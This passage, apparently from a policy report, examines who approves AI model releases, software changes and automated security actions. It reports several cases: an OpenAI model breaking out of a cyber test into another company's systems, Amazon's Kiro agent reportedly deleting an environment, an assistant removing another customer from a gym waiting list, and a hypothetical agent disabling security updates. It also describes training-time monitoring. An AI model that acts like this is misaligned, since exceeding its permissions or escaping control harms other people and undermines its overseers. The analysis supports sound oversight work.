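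A larger pause followed in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, which the company calls the Hugging Face incident, after the firm involved. OpenAI also had early evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August while staff ran smaller experiments.

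OpenAI also added a check during training. If automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default makes sense because a pause costs money, while a model that breaks out can do lasting damage. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

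OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover these safeguards in both training and deployment. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. If it adopts such a rule, approval will begin well before a model is ready for release.

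OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards rather than banning release, and in mid-November it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

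### Anthropic's research threshold and METR's criticism

Whether a company has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends heavily on who interprets the evidence. A company crosses it if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly helps to double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two without significant help from AI. Under Anthropic's policy, expecting this doubling is enough, even if the company has not yet observed it.

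In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition, explaining that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. But it also means that Anthropic can change the threshold its own models are tested against.

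METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August Risk Report with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment published the same day, 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up.

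Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with the system card (safety report) for the new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerned one model while the filing relied on what the company expected from future models.

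The rule that can make outside review compulsory applies when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Read literally, the rule would not apply to a finding about the company's general progress if no current model had crossed the threshold. Crossing it also does not automatically stop training or release, because the company promises to delay only in the competitive situations described above.

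METR's access gave it grounds to disagree publicly with Anthropic, which would have been hard for someone who had read only the published report. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, and in the separate assessment it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, so readers at least know that something is missing.

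On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer than six weeks if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic therefore sometimes restricts employees' use of a model in advance, which goes beyond what its policy on reporting internal models requires.

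### Disclosure in California, acceptance criteria in the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how they manage risk but does not require an official to approve a model before its release. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

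The law affects how companies approve models by requiring the framework to describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must follow the procedure they publish, but a weak procedure may be enough to comply. The law defines frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, so a very capable model trained with less could fall outside it.

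The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. These duties are separate from the oversight duties in Article 14. A company that signs the code sets criteria for acceptable risk, evaluates each model against them and commits not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. It also gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

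The code thus requires an approval decision, but the company makes it. Regulators receive the company's reasoning but need not agree before the model goes on sale. After that, the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The regulators' role is closer to on-the-loop control than to prior approval, because the release goes ahead unless they intervene.

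### Early access and export controls in the United States

A June 2026 executive order set up what it called a voluntary framework for the US government to examine frontier models before release. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains that agencies were to develop a classified testing process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and supporters of market-led development welcomed the fact that the framework was voluntary.

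The government soon used a stronger power, export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice. The order's disclaimer is correct about its text, since a developer that declines to share a model breaks no rule in it. But the official who makes the voluntary request can also stop the sale, and a developer that has watched the government pull a competitor's models three days after a major launch has a strong reason to seek agreement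 first.

One forced withdrawal and one limited release are not enough to show that every developer now needs permission. If this is licensing, it is also less predictable than ordinary licensing, where applicants can usually find out the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal. The framework's capability threshold comes from a classified process, and in early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company could share its model for 30 days and still not know what counts as approval or who grants it.

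### Can a company approve its own product?

Company release policies violate separation of duties at the highest level. The chief executive, who needs revenue from a new model, also decides, alone or with one colleague, whether it is safe to sell. The company may lose customers and its lead over competitors if it delays a release, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company.

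The companies' policies show this pressure. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause partly because competitors might not do the same. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI similarly reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Each company can defend this as realistic, since a pause by one developer may do little if the others continue. But if every company reasons this way, a single careless competitor can lower the standard for all of them.

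The companies can reply that their officers do say no, and the restrictions and pauses of 2026 show that they sometimes will, even when it hurts the company. These cases are weaker evidence that officers would refuse when a competitor was about to overtake them. OpenAI's August pause followed a security incident that had already happened, and OpenAI did not name the person who ordered it in its announcement. Anthropic's November delay may not have hurt its investors, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news.

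That market reaction also gives some support to a second reply, that caution can be good for business. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that recruits, customers and journalists can see. It offers less protection against a lenient reading of an ambiguous test, because few people outside the company would notice it.

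Outside assessors address that weakness more directly. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. These measures make it harder for an executive to hide a bad decision, but they don't give assessors or employees the authority to stop a release.

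Anthropic concedes much of the objection. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. One option he raises is to let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when developers must pause training. Unlike an embedded assessor, that body could refuse permission, and it would not lose revenue by doing so. But it would need enough access and expertise to judge evidence that the developers themselves find ambiguous.

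## How organisations approve model updates and software changes

Companies rarely release a frontier model, but they update ordinary models and software all the time. For example, a bank retrains its fraud-detection model, or an engineer edits the code behind a checkout page. No executive could read every change, so organisations have had to choose which ones need a person's approval and who should give it. There have also been enough changes for researchers to study whether approval prevents failures.

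### A retrained fraud model

Suppose a payments company handles a million card payments a day, of which about 1,000 are fraudulent. A model scores each payment, and the company blocks those with high scores. Because fraudsters change their methods, engineers retrain the model every month. A typical process for replacing the old version has five steps:

1. An engineer adds the new version to a model registry, a catalogue of every version and the data, code and settings that produced it.
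2. Software tests the new version on payments that it did not see in training. It must catch at least 80% of the fraud and block no more than 0.5% of genuine payments.
3. The head of fraud risk reads the results and approves or rejects the version. The registry stores the decision and the approver's name.
4. The company sends 2% of payments to the new version and the rest to the old one, which engineers call a canary release.
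5. If the results are good after a week, the company raises the share in stages until the new version handles everything. If not, it rolls back by sending all payments to the old version again.

Software can do much of this work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such controls and described systems that automatically block an update if it misses a safety threshold or if nobody can verify its origin. Some systems also compute a digital fingerprint of the data, code and model during testing. Any change to these changes the fingerprint, so the company can check that the version it is running is the one the approver saw.

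Suppose a new version of a fraud-detection model catches 84% of the fraud in testing, while the old one catches 80%. The head of fraud risk adds nothing by confirming that the new version scored higher. But a person has to set the thresholds, because blocking 0.5% of genuine payments means refusing about 5,000 a day, and no test can determine whether catching another 40 frauds would justify refusing another 1,000 genuine payments.

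The approver may also know something that is missing from the data. Suppose the company has just signed a contract with a travel agency whose customers buy expensive tickets at short notice, often from abroad. The data include no such customers, so the new version could pass every test and then block many of them. An approver who knows about the contract can ask for another test before the release.

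During the canary release, someone also has to decide whether to wait for more evidence or go ahead without it. In a week, the new version handles 140,000 payments, of which about 140 are fraudulent. The company will soon notice if the new version blocks far more payments than the old one. But 140 frauds are too few to tell whether it catches 84% of fraud or 80%, because the margin of error is more than six percentage points. Cardholders may also take weeks to report a fraud.

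Research has concentrated on the parts of the approval process that software can handle. Nirujan and colleagues found that relatively few of the 44 studies they reviewed offered concrete ways to assign responsibility or include human decisions, and few tested their controls over long periods in real use.

The five steps also assume that the company knows when its model changes. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that a company renting a language model from a cloud provider may not know. The provider can update the model without notice and alter every application its customers have built on it, without approval from anyone at those companies. The researchers recommend testing continuously as well as after every change to the code, the model version or the prompt (the written instructions the model receives). A new prompt might improve the answers in 90% of cases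 and make some of the rest worse.

### Three designs for approval

The strictest design requires approval for every change. A standard model is CM-3, the change-control requirement in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies apply CM-3 to systems whose failure would do serious harm. An agency first decides which types of change to control. Someone must then review each proposed change of those types, consider its effects on security and privacy, and approve or reject it. The agency keeps a record and assigns a body, such as a change board, to oversee the process. For the most sensitive systems, software must also block each change until it is approved.

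If the payments company used a board that met every two weeks, a new fraud model would wait a week on average. During that week, the old model would miss about 40 more frauds a day than the new one, or about 280 in total. The delay may be justified if the board catches a bad model, but it would also hold back good ones.

A second design combines peer review with automatic checks. Its best-known advocate is DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* recommends that another member of the same team approve each change before it joins the main code. Peer review preserves separation of duties because nobody can change the live system alone. The reviewer also knows the code, though a teammate may share the author's assumptions and deadlines. Software can add firm limits, for example by rejecting a change that would raise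 computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

In its current guidance, DORA warns against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then have less time for the risky ones. It advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and to make the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. This advice can fit with NIST's approach, because CM-3 lets an agency decide which changes to control and does not require a board to approve each one. A colleague's recorded review could therefore be enough for many changes.

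The third design is pre-authorisation, in which someone approves a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

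For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, as long as each new version performs at least as well as the old one on a specified test. The manufacturer can send versions that pass to hospitals without another FDA review. It cannot use the plan to release a version that fails, or to make the software look for tumours as well, since that would change the device's purpose.

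The FDA has over-the-loop control here, since it approves the limits and the test methods but does not see each result before release. This works if the manufacturer can predict what will change and design a convincing test for it. The head of fraud risk could similarly pre-authorise every monthly retraining that uses the same data sources and passes the same tests. But the version that blocks the travel agency's customers would meet both conditions, and this time nobody would question it before release. A good plan would also list events that suspend the permission, such as the arrival of a new kind of customer.

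### Whether approval boards reduce failures

DORA's 2019 survey of almost 1,000 software professionals is the best-known evidence on approval boards. DORA sorted their teams into four performance groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if their organisation required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes. Those with a clear approval process, whatever its form, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

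The first result partly follows from how DORA defined the groups. Teams in the lowest group release changes at most once a month and take at least a month to get a change live. The wait for a board that meets monthly is enough by itself to move a team towards that group.

A stronger argument against approval boards is that DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. It did find support for the idea that slow approval could backfire by leading teams to save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which tend to fail more often.

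DORA concludes that adding approvals after a failure will make things worse, but a survey can't establish cause. An organisation with fragile software may have set up an approval board because its changes kept failing. Respondents also described their own workplaces, and DORA's reported 3% margin of error would hold only for a random sample of software professionals. DORA also counted a change as a failure only if it degraded a service and needed a fix. A fraud model that wrongly blocks travellers can run for months without an outage, so DORA's data wouldn't show the benefit of a board that caught this problem.

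Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, because it collected figures from financial firms on almost a million changes. In a review published in 2021, it reported that boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and that some had not rejected any in 2019. A board that approves every change could still be useful, since engineers may prepare more carefully when they expect questions, but its value would depend on that indirect effect. The FCA also found, in a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki, that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes, which fits DORA's explanation about batches.

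Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* likewise linked effective change management to automated testing and much less manual approval. This evidence is weaker because both companies sell automation tools.

DORA would keep the boards but give them work they are better placed to do than a teammate, such as coordinating teams whose changes affect one another and deciding when an early launch is worth the business risk.

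### Approval of AI-written code

DORA's current advice on approval relies on the 2019 survey, which predates the widespread use of AI to write code. DORA's later surveys suggest that AI makes failures more common. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*.

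The next survey, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), gathered responses from nearly 5,000 professionals. TechTarget (2025) reported that the share of developers using AI had risen from 76% to 90% in a year. AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery, but it was still associated with less stable delivery. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarised the finding as higher throughput, but often with less stability.

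The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), attributes three figures to a DORA report on the financial return from AI: incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose by 242%, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. The first two can't describe the same teams unless those teams cut their number of pull requests by more than half, which is unlikely when AI is helping them to write more code. The third increase is smaller but still matters. If a team goes from releasing 100 changes a month with a 5% failure rate to releasing 130 with a 6% failure rate, its monthly failures rise from five to about eight.

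Peer review can limit this damage only if people read the code. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's shared record. When developers skip that check, the reviewer may be the only person who reads the code.

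### Amazon's outages

Amazon faced two public disputes in early 2026 about whether AI tools had caused its outages and how it had changed its approval rules in response. In the first, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

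Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon did not confirm or deny in its statement that Kiro had deleted anything.

These accounts are compatible, because a user can mistakenly grant an agent overly broad permissions, which then let it take a drastic step without asking anyone. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

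The second dispute followed outages in Amazon's online shop in March 2026. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* explains that Amazon already had ordinary code reviews, so the sign-off would add a separate rule for AI output.

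Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Proceed with caution* that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon said that in that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. However, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper had seen two versions of the briefing, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

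Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported a broader 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. According to NDTV's summary of that report, two people must review an engineer's work before a change, the engineer must document the change in an approval tool, and software checks it against Amazon's reliability rules. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of a rule for AI-assisted changes. These can both be true, because a rule for all changes to critical systems is not specific to AI. Engineers who use AI tools on those systems would still need more approvals than before.

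The reset combines the extra approvals that DORA warns against with the automatic checks that it recommends. Without failure rates from before and during the 90 days, outsiders can't tell whether either helped. But extra reviewers alone would probably not have prevented the largest outage, on 5 March, when Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. According to the internal documents, someone deployed a change without using the formal approval process. To prevent that, Amazon would need software that blocks a change until the approvals are in place, as NIST requires for the most sensitive federal systems.

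## Which security actions need approval, and what waiting costs

Engineers can usually hold back a software change until a colleague has read it, because the old version keeps working in the meantime. During an attack, though, the intruder can use every minute the defenders spend deciding. Security teams therefore let software take some actions on its own and leave others to people. Which actions they should automate depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, how much harm waiting would do, and how likely the alarm is to be real.

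### From alert to recovery

The response to the hospital computer encrypting a shared drive has four stages. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes what AI can do in each.

In the first stage, software groups related alerts, discards likely false alarms and ranks the rest. People don't usually approve each of these steps, even though discarding an alert about a real attack can mean that no analyst ever looks at it.

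The analyst then has to find out whether the encryption is an attack or something harmless, such as a new backup program, by collecting logs from several tools and checking who was using the computer. Gathering the information needed for a judgement can take most of an hour, according to Sasha Slankamenac of the IT firm Dariel, quoted in *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026). An AI agent can do much of this work and give the analyst a summary with the evidence attached. It rarely needs approval because reading logs doesn't change anything on the system.

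A person most often decides at the third stage, containment, where the options include disconnecting the computer, disabling the user's account and blocking the attacker's server. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to let software act alone only when the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance. In uncertain cases, the agency says, the software should propose a step for a human to review. It also recommends human approval for any "state-changing" action, which seems to include disconnecting a computer. These recommendations are consistent only if advance approval counts as human approval.

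In the last stage, recovery, the hospital wipes the computer and restores the files from a backup. Restoring a shared drive can overwrite everything staff have saved since the backup, including the night's medication records, so the agency wants a person to approve it. The hospital can wait longer for approval at this stage because the attacker has already lost access.

### Access requests and urgent patches

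Suppose an engineer needs administrator rights over a hospital's patient database to repair a fault. The engineer states the reason and how long the work will take, the database's owner approves the request, and the system issues a credential that expires when the job is done. If nobody answers, the engineer waits. Waiting is usually safe, but not when the fault is an emergency, so many hospitals have special accounts that give immediate access and alert someone to review the use afterwards.

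An urgent patch is harder to schedule. Someone has to find the affected computers, test the patch, approve it, install it and check that it worked. A bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect, so organisations have traditionally wanted a person to decide when to install it. But attackers can use the flaw until the patch is installed.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) moves this decision earlier. It advises large organisations to patch internet-facing services automatically if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or they can easily undo one. It also asks boards to accept in advance that these services will have occasional brief outages, including from bad patches. This gives boards over-the-loop control of patching.

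| Action | Who usually decides | If the action is wrong | If it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding an alert | Software | Nobody investigates a real attack | Analysts have more to read |
| Isolating a laptop | Software or an analyst | One employee loses some work | The attacker may reach other computers |
| Isolating a hospital server | A senior analyst or manager | Wards lose access to records | The attacker may steal or encrypt the records |
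| Restoring from a backup | A manager | Staff lose recent data | The system stays offline longer |
| Granting administrator access | The system's owner | Someone gains power they should not have | A repair takes longer |
| Installing an urgent patch | The system's owner, or software under a standing rule | The service fails | Attackers can use the flaw |

### The joint guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released by the Australian Signals Directorate around 1 May 2026, is the most detailed official advice on what AI agents may do without human approval. The agency wrote the voluntary guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

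The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Approval gates help stop an agent from drifting from a low-risk task into a riskier one.

Under the guidance, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. They rate each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they could reverse it. The agencies give the example of an agent that, told to maximize a system's uptime, turns off security updates to avoid restarts. If that agent could also choose when to ask for permission, it could turn off the updates without anyone's approval.

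High-impact actions must wait for a person's approval. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the organisation's network (network egress). Moderate-stakes actions need only the agreement of several agents, while high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should by default stop and refer the matter to a human.

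Under the agencies' guidance, a request to delete logs is quarantined until a person approves it. One of their scenarios shows why. A company lets an agent install patches and gives it wide permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch on every computer and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses the record of what passed through its firewall. This is one of the easiest approval rules to justify, since keeping old logs for another day does almost no harm.

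The rule for moderate-stakes actions is weaker because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. The agencies also warn that a single compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and how they reach agreement. Consensus is more convincing if the agents use different models and examine the evidence separately, but the guidance does not require this or define "moderate".

"Network egress" is a broad category. An agent sends traffic out of the network whenever it looks up a web page, so requiring approval for all egress could produce hundreds of approval requests a day. An organisation would probably have to approve a list of safe destinations in advance and have people review only the others.

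When an agent is defending a network, stopping to ask by default has the same drawback as in the hospital example. The Australian agency's later advice on network defence addresses this by allowing automated responses that are pre-approved, narrow and reversible.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a cyber test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. The agency told organisations to set clear approval points for higher-risk activities, make sure they can reverse an agent's actions where necessary, and give agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability grows.

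The incident also shows that approval gates control only the actions that pass through them. The models got out of their test environment partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in other software, and an agent that finds such a route can act without approval. The agency therefore combines approval with isolation, minimal permissions and continuous monitoring.

In the second, much smaller incident, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly when those actions might affect other users. A rule requiring approval for changes to another person's records would catch this case, which a list of high-impact tasks would miss because few designers would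 include gym bookings.

### Industrial equipment

Official advice is more cautious about operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from several other countries, advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

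The agencies distinguish between AI that makes recommendations and AI that controls equipment. If a model predicts that a generator will soon fail, engineers can put its recommendation through their normal change process. But if it adjusts the generator directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices. For AI that controls equipment, the agencies suggest adding points where a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees with the first. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

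This advice does not require human approval for every emergency shutdown. Conventional safety devices have long stopped machines faster than an operator could, and engineers can test a fixed pressure limit far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

### A model of the cost of waiting

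A simple model can test the response argument by showing when human review is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a wrong containment, *r* the damage a real attack does per minute, and *t* the minutes a human review takes. The figures below are illustrative.

If the software acts at once, the hospital pays *C* whenever the alert is false, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Suppose instead that the software waits for a reviewer who is always right and whose time is free. The hospital then avoids every wrong containment, but each real attack runs for another *t* minutes, so the average cost is *p* × *r* × *t*. Acting at once is cheaper when:

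*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rt*)

Suppose a real attack does $500 of damage a minute and a review takes 20 minutes, so waiting costs $10,000 if the attack is real. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000 in lost work, the software should isolate it without waiting when the probability of a real attack is above 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%. This means acting on some alerts that are probably false. If wrongly isolating a server that holds patient records costs $500,000, the threshold rises to 500,000 / 510,000, or about 98%, and the software should wait for a person when the probability is lower than that.

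The answer also depends on how long the review takes:

| Minutes of review | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the server |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 17% | 98% |
| 50 | 7% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 83% |

The 50-minute row is close to Slankamenac's estimate of how long an analyst may need to gather evidence. If an agent gathers it and the analyst decides in five minutes, waiting for a person does much less harm. Better AI can therefore strengthen the case for human approval as well as weaken it. The last row describes a queue. If ten alerts arrive together and one analyst spends 20 minutes on each, the decision on the tenth comes after 200 minutes.

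A team can also contain the computer first and then review the decision. Suppose the hospital loses $2,000 for each minute the server is offline, and the analyst reconnects it after 20 minutes if the alert was false. A wrong containment then costs $40,000 instead of $500,000, and the threshold falls from 98% to 80%. This works only if reconnecting the server ends the harm. Reconnecting it would not help a patient who received the wrong drug while the records were unavailable.

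### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers sometimes approve the isolation of a healthy computer, and sometimes refuse to isolate one that is under attack. Let *k* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong containments that the reviewer blocks. Let *b* be the share of justified containments that the reviewer blocks by mistake, and *L* the further damage when an attack continues as a result. Acting at once is now cheaper when:

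*p* > *kC* / (*kC* + *rt* + *bL*)

If a reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and wrongly blocks the action in 10% of real attacks, with each false block causing $200,000 of further damage, the threshold falls from 17% to 5% for the laptop and from 98% to 93% for the server, because both kinds of mistake make waiting less worthwhile. Even this fairly unreliable reviewer is worth waiting for before isolating the server, unless the software is at least 93% sure the attack is real. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, which lowers the threshold to zero because waiting only adds delay.

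*p* is the hardest number to find. A security product may label an alert "95% confident" without being right 95% of the time. To check, a team can count how many of its last few hundred alerts with that score were real. This requires analysts to investigate alerts properly, including some that the software has already handled.

### How fast intruders move

Damage often jumps when an intruder moves from the first computer to a second, rather than building up at the steady rate used in the model. Security companies call the time this move takes the breakout time. CrowdStrike, which sells automated detection and response, reported an average breakout time of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds.

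If an attacker takes 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, a 20-minute review ends in time only if the alert arrives in the first nine minutes. If the alert arrives later, isolating one laptop is no longer enough by the time the review ends. The team may also have to disconnect a server, which raises the cost of the decision from $2,000 to $500,000. No human review could have prevented the attacker from spreading in the case where it took 27 seconds.

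CrowdStrike profits when customers worry about speed, and its average covers only the intrusions it observed. Other vendor data suggest less urgency. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that in 2024 intruders had been inside a network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. Waiting another 20 minutes would make little difference in many of those cases, unless the intruder had just begun to encrypt or steal files. The kind of activity that triggered the alert is therefore a better guide than average breakout time to how long a person can take to decide.

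Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports the Australian agency's view that the most capable AI models are cutting the time attackers need to exploit new flaws from days to hours. That leaves less time to approve a patch, but an analyst cannot use it to estimate how quickly an intruder will spread through a hospital.

### A fast update that crashed millions of computers

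On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update to help its security software detect new attacks. The update made Windows computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start were unable to download the correction. In many cases someone had to delete the faulty file by hand at the machine. The update was therefore very hard for customers to reverse, even though it looked easy to reverse from CrowdStrike's side. Anyone who pre-authorises an action because it is reversible should check that it can still be undone after it has gone wrong.

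CrowdStrike's customers had no way to approve the update before it was installed. Some had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting did not cover this type of update. An approver probably would not have caught the fault, though. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and CrowdStrike's own checking program had missed the error. A staged release would have helped more. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

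### The PHP patches of October 2026

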